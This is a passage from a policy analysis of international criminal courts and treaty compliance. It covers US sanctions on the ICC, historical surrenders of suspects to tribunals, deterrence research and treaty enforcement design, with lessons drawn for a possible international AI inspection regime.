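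Russia wants to imprison the Court's president, Akane, because she was one of the three judges who issued Putin's warrant. The United States has blocked her assets. The Russian measures do less damage than the American ones because neither the Court nor its bank depends on anything that Russia controls. They limit where the judges can safely travel, much as the Court's warrant limits Putin's travel.

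### How a financial sanction stops a court from working

The Treasury put the Court on its list of "specially designated nationals", which freezes any assets in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it. Four licences limit the effect for now, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One allows the transactions needed to keep the Court running, for a period of 180 days. The others cover information technology, the staff pension plan and the Court's detainees. The 180-day licence expires on 7 April 2027 (Jimenez Martinez, *Regret Is Not a Defence*, 2026), and the sanctions will take full effect then unless Washington extends it.

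An American sanctions list could stop the Court, even though the Court is in the Netherlands and gets most of its money from governments, because its banks need access to dollars. Suppose Japan sends its yearly contribution in euros to the Court's account at a Dutch bank. No American takes part and no dollars move, but the bank also handles dollars for other customers, and for that it needs banks in New York. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions* explains that a foreign firm is liable if it causes an American firm to break the sanctions, and that the Treasury can also list a foreign firm for giving "material support" to someone already listed. Access to dollars is worth far more to the bank than the Court's account, so its safest course is to close the account.

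Sanctioned officials have already had European bank accounts closed and credit cards blocked, according to Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the Court. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) warns that if the Court lost its own account, it could not easily receive contributions or pay its staff and suppliers. If the United States sanctioned the whole Court, any Americans on the staff would have to resign, obtain a licence or risk prosecution at home. Dawn's *US weighs sanctions against entire ICC; staff paid in advance as precaution* (2025) reported that the Court paid its staff in advance in September 2025, when officials feared that such sanctions were days away.

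The Court is also vulnerable because American companies supply many of the computer systems that hold prosecutors' files and correspondence. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the Court. *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot* (Anderson, 2026) discusses the Court's need to end its reliance on American technology. The information technology licence may give the Court more time to do that than it has to find a bank, but the Treasury can revoke a licence at any time.

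The Court has had time to prepare. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor under sanctions, described some of the preparations to the Financial Times, according to The News International's *ICC ‘buffered’ itself against US sanctions, deputy prosecutor says* (2026). But nobody has yet solved the banking problem. The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) reported that in November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called finding a solution "challenging".

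Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights want the European Central Bank to open an account for the Court, which the bank's statute allows it to do for international organisations. This looks like the most promising idea, because a central bank does not compete for customers and would be an awkward target for American sanctions. The Court would still need suppliers willing to take its money.

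The European Union could also use its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU names. Berendsen has called it the "nuclear option" (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). The EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared the US Treasury more than a fine at home.

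MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the Court's judges are suing the American government to overturn their listings and the executive order. Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organisations filed another suit in August. A ruling could remove the whole problem, but neither case has to be decided before the sanctions deadline.

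An inspectorate for AI would be exposed to the same pressure. It would need a bank, and it might well use software and cloud servers supplied by the companies it was inspecting.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a short joint declaration with four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the Court and nuclear war (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They described state consent and the immunity of state officials as "of paramount importance" and warned the Court and "other similar bodies" against abusing their jurisdiction.

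Reuters later described this as a call to exclude sitting heads of state from the Court's jurisdiction. The text is vaguer. It refers to immunity for state officials in general, and the leaders proposed no amendment, named no case and promised no action. Putin, the only one of the three with a warrant against him, gained the most. Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026) notes that the leaders discussed the war in Ukraine but left it out of the declaration. The declaration also comes close to answering Lieblich's question. If state consent is paramount, the warrant for Putin is as objectionable as a warrant for an American would be, and Trump has now endorsed that principle.

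The principle need not threaten an AI treaty that the three countries sign, because signing is consent. But the phrase "other similar bodies" suggests that all three would resist any international body with more power over their officials than they had specifically accepted, and perhaps any that could claim jurisdiction over their citizens because another country is a member.

### How the Assembly responded

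The Assembly of States Parties had planned to hold its 2026 session at the UN in New York. The International Criminal Court (2026) explains that the Assembly's Bureau moved the session to The Hague in September because American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept out some of the Court's elected officials, delegates and campaigners. According to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), the Bureau also cut the session from eleven days to eight, ending on 7 December.

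On the last day, the 125 members unanimously approved terms for talks with Washington. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that a contact group of up to eleven members, including the Netherlands, will talk to non-members and give priority to getting US sanctions lifted. The group must report every month and cannot make decisions for the members. The resolution reaffirms the independence of judges and prosecutors and the Rome Statute, under which the Court can prosecute sitting heads of state. The Assembly did not adopt American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders.

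Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the resolution does not let the group agree to drop an investigation or rewrite the statute. That protects the Court's independence but leaves the group with little to offer. The State Department has said that the 180 days are for members to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The members have used the first 59 days to agree on who would negotiate.

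The Court's members could not meet the main demand by April even if they wanted to, because narrowing its jurisdiction over non-members' citizens would mean amending the Rome Statute. The amendment would take effect only a year after seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of the current 125, had ratified it. Dropping a warrant is up to the judges. Individual governments can, however, quickly promise Washington that they will not surrender Americans to the Court, as many did after 2002. If the contact group fails, the United States could well start asking for such promises again.

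## When did governments cooperate, and did the courts deter crimes?

International courts have sometimes obtained suspects whom governments had sheltered for years, usually after others had pressured those governments to hand them over. This happened at the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda and at the Special Court for Sierra Leone.

### How the Yugoslav tribunal accounted for 161 suspects

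The Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) reports that it indicted 161 people and that none remains at large. In 2011 the BBC's *At a glance* counted 126 finished cases, including 64 sentences and 13 acquittals. The other 49 ended without a verdict, for example because the accused died, prosecutors withdrew the charges or a national court took over. Everyone who was alive and still wanted ended up in custody, compared with 42 per cent at the ICC.

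When Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, the tribunal had existed for two years and held one defendant. The peace agreement that December brought some 60,000 NATO-led troops to Bosnia. They had permission to arrest suspects they came across, but commanders feared reprisals and did not search for them. That changed on 10 July 1997, when British special forces arrested one suspect in the town of Prijedor and shot dead another who had opened fire. NATO troops went on to arrest more than two dozen people, and the feared wave of reprisals never came. According to Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić began to worry about the tribunal around then.

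The troops never caught either man. They could not reach suspects in Serbia and Croatia, so the tribunal needed those governments to cooperate. Both governments wanted things that the United States and the European Union could provide. In October 1997, ten Bosnian Croats surrendered after the United States threatened to oppose international loans to Croatia, their patron. The table lists the best-known later cases.

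| Suspect | Charges made public | Outside pressure | Arrest | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodan Milošević, former president of Serbia and Yugoslavia | May 1999 | US aid deadline, 31 March 2001; donors' conference, 29 June 2001 | 1 April 2001; sent to The Hague on 28 June | US aid continued; donors pledged about $1.3 billion |
| Ante Gotovina, Croatian general | July 2001 | EU postponed Croatia's entry talks, 16 March 2005 | 7 December 2005, in Spain | Entry talks opened on 3 October 2005 |
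| Radovan Karadžić | July 1995 | EU signed an agreement with Serbia in April 2008 but withheld its trade benefits | 21 July 2008 | Trade benefits from late 2009 |
| Ratko Mladić | July 1995 | EU decision due on Serbia's candidacy | 26 May 2011 | Candidate status, March 2012 |
| Goran Hadžić, Croatian Serb leader | July 2004 | The same decision | 20 July 2011 | The same |

The timing of Milošević's arrest and transfer closely matched outside pressure. Police moved to arrest him as the American deadline expired, and Serbia's prime minister, Zoran Đinđić, sent him to The Hague the day before the donors met. In early 2005, while the EU was deciding whether Serbia was ready for talks on closer ties, about a dozen Serb suspects gave themselves up in four months.

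Pressure worked much less well on a government that was unwilling or divided. Milošević endured sanctions and a NATO bombing campaign without surrendering anyone important, and he was already out of office when Serbia gave him up. The EU suspended its talks with Serbia in May 2006 because Mladić was still free, then resumed them 13 months later although he had not been caught. Karadžić had been a fugitive for almost 13 years when Serbia caught him, two weeks after a more pro-European government took office. Serbia found Mladić three years later.

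On 3 October 2005, the tribunal's chief prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told EU ministers that Croatia was now cooperating fully, and the EU opened accession talks that day. Gotovina was still at large, but two months later Croatian intelligence helped Spanish police find him in Tenerife. In effect, the prosecutor certified cooperation and the EU rewarded it, which gave the tribunal influence over governments that it could not have had on its own.

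The governments that cooperated also faced a backlash at home. The Yugoslav prime minister resigned over Milošević's transfer. In March 2003 men from a criminal gang and a special police unit, who opposed both further transfers and a planned crackdown on organised crime, assassinated Đinđić. Croatian veterans held mass protests in support of Gotovina, whom the tribunal's appeal judges acquitted in 2012. Serbia did not always cooperate afterwards. From 2015, while negotiating to join the EU, it refused to hand over politicians whom the tribunal wanted for allegedly intimidating witnesses.

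### Rwanda, Liberia, the Philippines and Germany

The tribunal for Rwanda had an easier task because its suspects had lost a war and fled. Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, had been close to the old regime and said in October 1995 that he would keep the tribunal's investigators out. In July 1997 he reversed his position, and Kenyan police arrested seven suspects in one operation. They included Jean Kambanda, prime minister during the genocide, who later pleaded guilty. Kenya's former allies no longer held power, and handing them over improved its relations with Rwanda's new government.

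The last arrests took much longer. At the start of 2020, eight of the tribunal's suspects were still missing. French police caught Félicien Kabuga, a businessman accused of financing the killers, near Paris that May, and South African police caught another in 2023. By May 2024 prosecutors had established that the other six were dead.

Rwanda's government cooperated with the tribunal only while prosecutors pursued the government's enemies. In 2002, when prosecutors were also investigating the army that had ended the genocide and taken power, the government made it so hard for witnesses to travel that trials had to stop. The next year, the Security Council gave the Rwandan cases to a new prosecutor. The tribunal never charged anyone from that army.

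**Charles Taylor.** The UN and Sierra Leone's government set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which charged Taylor, then president of neighboring Liberia, with crimes committed by rebels he had backed in Sierra Leone. The court published the indictment in June 2003 while he was in Ghana for peace talks, but Ghana let him fly home. That August he resigned and accepted asylum in Nigeria under a deal that helped end Liberia's civil war.

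In March 2006 Liberia's new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand over Charles Taylor. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, agreed but did not arrest him, and Taylor disappeared. Obasanjo was about to meet President George W. Bush at the White House, which indicated that the meeting was in doubt. Nigerian border guards caught Taylor on 29 March, and Obasanjo met Bush the same day. Judges later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

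Nigeria had no treaty duty to the Special Court, so the law can't explain why it surrendered Charles Taylor. The surrender spared Nigeria a humiliation in Washington and helped Liberia please the donors it relied on. But it also broke a promise of asylum, which may make other leaders less willing to accept such an offer. Dancy cites research suggesting that limits on exile for leaders responsible for atrocities can prolong wars.

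**Rodrigo Duterte.** In January 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said his government would "not lift a finger" to help the ICC investigate Duterte, his predecessor. Marcos had won office in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, the vice-president. The alliance collapsed, and in February 2025 the lower house of Congress impeached her. Police arrested Duterte in Manila on 11 March. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Judicial & Other Developments* (2025) records his surrender to the court the next day.

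An article on Völkerrechtsblog attributes Duterte's arrest to a feud within the government rather than to any commitment to the Court, which seems right. The arrest removed a rival of Marcos, but it hurt Marcos in the elections two months later, when Duterte's allies did better than expected in the Senate races and Davao elected Duterte mayor while he was in detention.

Germany's arrest of **Khaled El Hishri**, a senior figure at Tripoli's Mitiga prison, is the hardest of these cases to explain by rewards for cooperating. German police detained him at Berlin's airport on 16 July 2025 on a secret ICC warrant, according to Qantara's *The "angel of death" on trial*. Germany surrendered him after four and a half months of court proceedings. In July 2026 the ICC's judges unanimously confirmed 17 counts against him, which Human Rights Watch's *ICC Greenlights First Case to Move to Trial* (2026)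 describes as a milestone for Libya. He denies the charges.

Italy had released Osama Njeem, another Libyan prison official, only six months before. No outside power seems to have offered Germany anything for the arrest, but Germany also had little to lose by making it. Germany has no Mediterranean coast and depends less directly than Italy does on Libyan forces to stop migrants. Libya's government had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in May 2025, and its troops had fought the militia that ran Mitiga that same month, so it had little reason to defend El Hishri. The case suggests that a government with a strong legal system will carry out an awkward duty when it risks little by doing so. It is weak evidence of what Germany would do if the suspect were an American official.

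### Did killings fall?

Courts might also change behaviour without arresting anyone. In 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that Netanyahu had put off demolishing Khan al-Ahmar, a Bedouin village in the West Bank, for fear of provoking the ICC's prosecutor, even though Israel had never joined the Court. Dancy collects anecdotes like this, which show that leaders notice the Court, but delaying a demolition is a small concession.

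Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, looked for a wider effect. They studied 101 countries that had experienced civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. They measured how many civilians each government or group deliberately killed each year, using mostly media reports. They chose killings because these are easier to count than rape or the recruitment of children.

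Jo and Simmons's main estimate is that a government that had joined the Court killed about 53 civilians for every 100 killed by a government that had not, holding constant regime type, civil war and killings by rebels. Governments that had written the Court's crimes into national law also killed fewer. Joining had a larger effect where local human rights groups were multiplying and where governments received more foreign aid, and a much weaker effect where they received none. Jo and Simmons infer that members fear social penalties, such as the anger of donors, as well as prison.

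The evidence that the Court deterred rebels was weaker. A country's decision to join appeared to have no effect on them, but they seemed to kill about 17 per cent fewer civilians when the prosecutor became more active. After Michael Broache found duplicate entries in the data, Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction that reduces this effect to about 11 per cent and makes it only marginally significant. The correction also suggests that rebels in member countries killed roughly 70 per cent more civilians. The results for governments did not change.

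Dancy's own study covers nearly all countries from 1989 to 2020 and compares each country with itself over time. He estimates that joining the Court was associated with about 30 fewer deaths a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This weakens the case that membership by itself saves lives, although the study is not an exact replication because he used more countries and a different statistical model. Being under investigation, by contrast, was associated with about 370 fewer deaths a year.

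That figure is hard to take literally. It is seven times the average number of killings in a country in a year, so it must come from a few very violent places. Prosecutors also tend to open investigations when violence is unusually bad, and it often subsides from a peak whether or not a court gets involved. Dancy left out Rwanda in 1994, an extreme case, because including it made international courts look enormously effective. The tribunal there arrived just after the genocide, when killing had already collapsed. Without Rwanda in 1994, temporary tribunals were associated with 165 more deaths a year, probably because the Security Council creates tribunals in the middle of atrocities.

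His most original result is that killings fell as courts handed down more and longer sentences, even in countries with no case of their own. He thinks sentences work by teaching people that such acts are wrong rather than by frightening them. But in his global model, every country has the same running total of sentences in a given year, so any other worldwide change could produce the same pattern. Jo and Simmons's measure of the prosecutor's activity has this weakness too.

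Studies of single countries have found mixed effects. According to Dancy's review, joining the Court did little to restrain Kenyan security forces, but killings declined once an investigation began. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one militia leader's conviction coincided with more atrocities, while another's surrender coincided with fewer. One study finds that the Court may deter only rebels, because they are more likely to be arrested, which is nearly the opposite of what Jo and Simmons found. Another finds that the Court's interventions may have made sexual violence by government forces worse.

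The Court may also affect what governments do in their own courts. Political Science Now's *Forcing War Criminals to Face Justice at Home* describes research by Bates, who finds that peace negotiators are more likely to promise trials or other forms of accountability when the Court is involved in their country, apparently to keep their own cases out of The Hague. That is how complementarity should work, though governments may not keep these promises.

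### Were the members going to behave anyway?

The weakest point in the case for deterrence is that governments choose whether to join the Court. Suppose 20 governments have decided to reform and each kill 20 civilians a year, while 20 others have not and each kill 80. If 15 of the reformers and 5 of the others join, and joining changes nobody's behaviour, members will kill an average of 35 civilians a year and non-members 65. Members then kill 46 per cent fewer civilians, almost exactly the effect that Jo and Simmons report, but the whole difference comes from which governments joined.

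Researchers try to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that resemble them. Jo and Simmons did so and got similar results. But they could match countries only on things they could measure, such as regime type, and they acknowledge that this does not completely solve the problem. For example, they could not match on a president's private decision to stop the killing, and a president who has made that decision may join the Court for the same reason.

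So it matters which countries join and why. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) followed 189 countries from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how quickly different kinds of countries joined the court, compared with autocracies that had no recent civil war.

| Type of country | Rate of joining (peaceful autocracies = 1) |
|---|---|
| Democracy, no recent civil war | 12.6 |
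| Autocracy, recent civil war | 2.8 |
| Democracy, recent civil war | 0.4 |

Peaceful democracies had almost nothing to fear from joining the Court. Autocracies that had just fought civil wars were more surprising members, because their own officials were at real risk of prosecution. Simmons and Danner argue that these governments joined because they could not otherwise convince their opponents that they would stop committing atrocities. Their own courts would never punish their officers, so they submitted to a court they did not control. Democracies with recent wars could make the promise through their own judges and had less need of the Court.

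They also find that autocracies that joined were nearly eight times as likely to see a year's pause in a civil war. But this estimate rests on 16 pauses in 28 countries, and the effect could be due to chance when they classify countries by the rule of law instead of democracy.

If Simmons and Danner are right, some governments joined because the treaty would constrain them, which is encouraging for any agreement meant to bind a reluctant state. Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin's *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013) instead finds that peaceful democracies are the most likely to join, and that autocracies with weak courts and a violent past tend to stay away. The two studies used much the same public record, so the conclusion evidently depends on how one classifies countries. Later behaviour favours Chapman and Chaudoin's view. By the end of 2024, only 46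 of the 125 members had accepted the amendments on the crime of aggression, and those 46 tended to be rich democracies that seldom start military disputes.

*Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court* (Goodliffe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2012) finds that whether and when a country joined the court also depended strongly on the states it relied on through trade, alliances and shared organisations. A country that joined to please its trading partners may have had no plans to reform, so any later improvement would be stronger evidence that joining made a difference. But it may also have had no intention of complying.

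The American campaign for non-surrender agreements provides a cleaner test, because it put new pressure on governments after many had joined the Court. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examines why some governments signed and others refused. American power and the threat to military aid explain some of the signatures. But many governments that refused stressed the Court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they had to keep their commitment. Kelley concludes that treaties constrain states as well as sort the willing from the unwilling.

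That reading seems fair, with two reservations. Governments like to present their choices as principled, and the EU was urging its members and candidates not to sign the agreements Washington proposed. A candidate that refused may have been keeping its word, or following the richer patron. Even so, some poor countries gave up American aid by refusing to sign, and it is hard to explain all of those refusals by self-interest.

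The evidence that joining the Court reduces killing is weak. The evidence that the Court's investigations reduce it is somewhat better but far from conclusive. The Court seems more likely to have a moderate effect on some governments than no effect, especially on those that need foreign money and have active critics at home.

### What the successful cases had in common

In the important arrests, the suspect did not control the government that surrendered him. Milošević, Kambanda, Taylor and Duterte had all left office, and Duterte's successor had become his enemy. No government surrendered its own sitting leader, even to the tribunals that the Security Council had created with binding powers.

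Governments' legal duties did not reliably predict whether they cooperated. The Council's resolution bound Belgrade from 1993, but Belgrade mostly ignored the tribunal until 2001. Nigeria had no such duty, yet it handed Taylor over. Belgrade's duty did give the EU and the United States something specific to demand, and the prosecutor could tell them whether Belgrade had complied.

When governments cooperated, an outsider was usually withholding something they wanted until they took a particular step. This pressure worked best when the deadline was close and the government was already inclined to give way. It worked badly when the EU relaxed its terms before Serbia had met them. Time also helped, because the Yugoslav tribunal outlasted the governments and army officers who protected Mladić. An AI inspectorate could not wait that long if a dangerous system were already in training.

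Hardly any of this has applied to a great power. In the successful cases, great powers applied the pressure. Washington set the deadline for Milošević and helped force Taylor's arrest, and American, British and French troops served in the force that made arrests in Bosnia. Jo and Simmons find that membership matters most for countries that depend on foreign aid, which the United States, China and Russia do not. Simmons and Danner find that countries with larger armed forces were slower to join. Western governments have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022, but none has offered to lift them if Russia hands over Putin.

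A change of government could in principle lead any country to surrender a former leader, since Duterte's arrest needed no outside pressure. But a 2002 law forbids the United States from cooperating with the International Criminal Court, so an American president who wanted to send a predecessor to The Hague would first have to find a way around it.

The Yugoslav tribunal did briefly have authority over great powers, because its jurisdiction covered NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which killed about 500 civilians. Del Ponte's office set up a committee to review the campaign, and in June 2000 she accepted its advice not to open an investigation. The committee thought that the law was unclear in places and that prosecutors were unlikely to obtain enough evidence. It also noted that NATO had answered questions about specific incidents only in general terms. There may have been no crimes to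 prosecute, but the tribunal had no way to make NATO governments answer its questions, and it relied on them for arrests and much of its money.

The clearest cases of great powers' own people being tried followed defeat in war. The 1919 peace treaty required Germany to hand over suspected war criminals, and the Allies presented a list of almost 900. Germany refused and offered to try them itself. Its court in Leipzig tried about a dozen men in 1921, acquitted several and gave the rest short sentences. In 1945 the Allies occupied the whole country before they tried its leaders at Nuremberg, so they did not need a German government to hand anyone over.

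## Which design features made other treaties work?

International criminal courts are an unusually hard test of treaty compliance, because a government rarely gains directly when another government arrests a suspect. Treaties on weapons, trade, pollution and money give governments a stake in whether the others comply, and often a way to retaliate if they don't.

### Two explanations of compliance

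Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had held senior government posts, argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, because they negotiated the terms and could have refused to sign. Officials then follow the treaty as they follow any standing rule, because ministries don't have time to reopen every decision. Chayes and Chayes admit that this is a working assumption that nobody could test in general. A test would have to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

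On their account, most breaches come from ambiguous rules, limited capacity or the time that change takes, rather than from bad faith. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before 1995, illustrates ambiguity. It forbade import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily". The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, illustrates limited capacity. Four years after governments signed it, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, and most of the others were poor countries that could not do so without help. Because change takes time, a government that looks like a violator may only be late. If these are the causes, clearer rules, technical help and persuasion will do more good than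 sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because governments choose easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts. Orchestras in her own district rehearse 75 per cent less because of budget cuts, while the rival district has made no such cuts. She hears about as few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, so counting mistakes can't show whether rehearsals matter.

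Their model shows why a more demanding treaty needs more enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from breaking the deal rises faster than the gain from keeping it. A cut of 5 per cent holds if a cheat faces two rounds of retaliation. Even if retaliation is permanent, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 per cent. The punishment has to hurt the cheat at least as much as cheating helps it, but it does not have to match the harm to the victim.

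The arms treaties of the 1970s fit this argument. SALT I froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and SALT II would have let the two arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and compliance suffered. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and did little about those it knew of.

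Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But governments can't bring about those changes whenever they need them, whereas they can write a penalty into a treaty.

Each side seems right about different treaties. Chayes and Chayes explain the ozone reports well. Their account fits the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution less well, because the text was clear, members had time to prepare, and some still missed their targets. A limit on the most capable AI systems would require the leading countries to give up a great deal, so Downs and colleagues' argument is more relevant to them. Ambiguity and capacity would matter more for a smaller member that does not know what companies are running in its data centres.

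### A condition for compliance

A government that weighs costs and benefits will comply with a treaty if

p × (S + R) > G

Here G is what a party would gain by cheating, and p is the chance that others find out. S is the average loss from the sanctions that would follow, including cases where nobody imposes any. R is the average loss when the other parties retaliate by abandoning the treaty too, or stop trusting the cheater in other dealings.

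Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 by secretly building more missiles than a treaty allows, and that others would find out 60 per cent of the time. If they found out, they would impose sanctions one time in five, and the government would lose 200, so S is 40. The other four times they would build more missiles themselves, and it would lose 150, so R is 120. The expected loss from cheating is 0.6 × (40 + 120), or 96, which is less than the gain of 100, so the government cheats. If the chance of detection rises to 70 per cent, the expected loss is 112 and it complies.

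A great power that nobody dares to sanction has an S of zero. It still complies, but only if the chance of detection exceeds 83 per cent. With sanctions but no retaliation, the expected loss from a violation falls to 24, and even certain detection would raise it only to 40.

Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), as summarized in Thompson's review, gives three reasons why selfish governments might keep a treaty: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) argues that none of these really applies to the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. When Mongolia let Putin leave instead of arresting him, for example, no other member could usefully have responded by releasing a suspect of its own. The argument goes slightly too far, since Serbia and Croatia handed people over to the Yugoslav tribunal when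 the European Union and the United States made benefits depend on it, although those penalties came from outside the tribunal's own rules.

The condition leaves out time, but a government that finishes cheating before anyone notices keeps the whole gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a government that secretly advances its AI while inspectors have the same chance of catching it each month. In its worked example, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the period that matters is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, although inspectors would take about 31 months on average to detect the cheating.

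That is encouraging only if every government calculates as the model assumes. One that cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or wants to win more than others realise, succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The figures imply that cheating takes about a year to succeed. To cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, inspectors would have to find violations about six times as fast, in about five months on average. *Agreements Have a Clock* also limits how much inspection a treaty can include, because being watched is a burden on each government, and above some level it would rather not sign.

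### What 224 studies found

In 2022, Hoffman and other researchers published the broadest test of treaties so far in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties and pooled the results of the 82 best. The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, and the outcomes ranged from trade flows to child labour. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the study for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

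Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas, the pooled effect was not distinguishable from zero. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results in the sample, including increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced no consequences. Among studies of social outcomes, two of the largest benefits came from GATT, a trade treaty, which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new members.

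For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers tested four design features: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman describe these as measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. The study's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. The definition matters here because, of the measures on that list, an ICC finding of non-cooperation would count only as shaming.

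This result is useful, but the evidence for it is not strong. To combine outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how confident one can be that an effect exists, but is a poor guide to its size. A 1 per cent improvement measured precisely can score higher than a 20 per cent improvement measured roughly. Governments also don't choose at random which treaties carry penalties. They may accept penalties only where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or only where they expect cheating, which would make it look less effective.

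Another finding is that treaties' effects are larger when measured from signature than from ratification, but it has the same weakness. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty changes how governments think. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already begun to change.

The sample leaves out treaties between two countries, which is its largest gap as a guide to an AI agreement. It therefore excludes nearly all nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

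The exception for trade has a plausible explanation. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade agreements rest on an exchange of concessions, so a government harmed by a breach can withdraw its own. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, because a government that mistreats its citizens does not harm other treaty members by doing so.

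### Trade bans and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. Every country has joined, and members have phased out about 98 per cent of the substances it controls, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It followed a 1985 framework treaty that required little beyond research and sharing information, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. The protocol added a 50 per cent cut, and in 1990 the members agreed on a complete phase-out.

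Two provisions of the Montreal Protocol gave reluctant governments financial reasons to join. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose its suppliers and export markets. South Korea, which made CFCs and exported goods containing them, joined in 1992. The protocol was also the first treaty in which richer members agreed to pay a significant share of poorer members' compliance costs.

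Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol achieved much. They cite economists who concluded that producers were already prepared to make the cuts, and note that most of the reduction came before ratification. This criticism is fair for the first cuts but less convincing for the later phase-out in China, India and other developing countries, which had been increasing their use of CFCs and had been promised money to stop.

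The Montreal Protocol's record against strong states is surprisingly good. Russia went on making CFCs after the 1996 deadline for industrial countries and told the other members that it could not afford to stop. They responded mainly with funding rather than threats, and Russian production ended in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. The following year, measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government moved against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

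Two things made it easier to stop China's illegal CFC-11 emissions under the Montreal Protocol. The gas drifted across borders, so China could not prevent detection, and it came from small insulating-foam factories that Beijing had no reason to protect. A state laboratory secretly training an AI model would be easier to hide, and its government would have a reason to protect it.

### Rules that are easy to check

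A treaty on oil pollution shows how much compliance can depend on the wording of a duty. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Nobody monitored the discharges, which ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil. The new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect.

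Inspectors could see the tanks while a ship was in harbour. Any government with a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, without asking the country where the ship was registered. A day's detention cost the owner about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Downs and colleagues use the case to argue that transparency was not enough, and they seem right, since the owners were responding to the threat of detention.

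### Inspection

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count treaty inspection clauses in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. They use a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Feature | Treaties between two parties | Treaties with many parties |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from an international institution | 4.9% | 47.4% |
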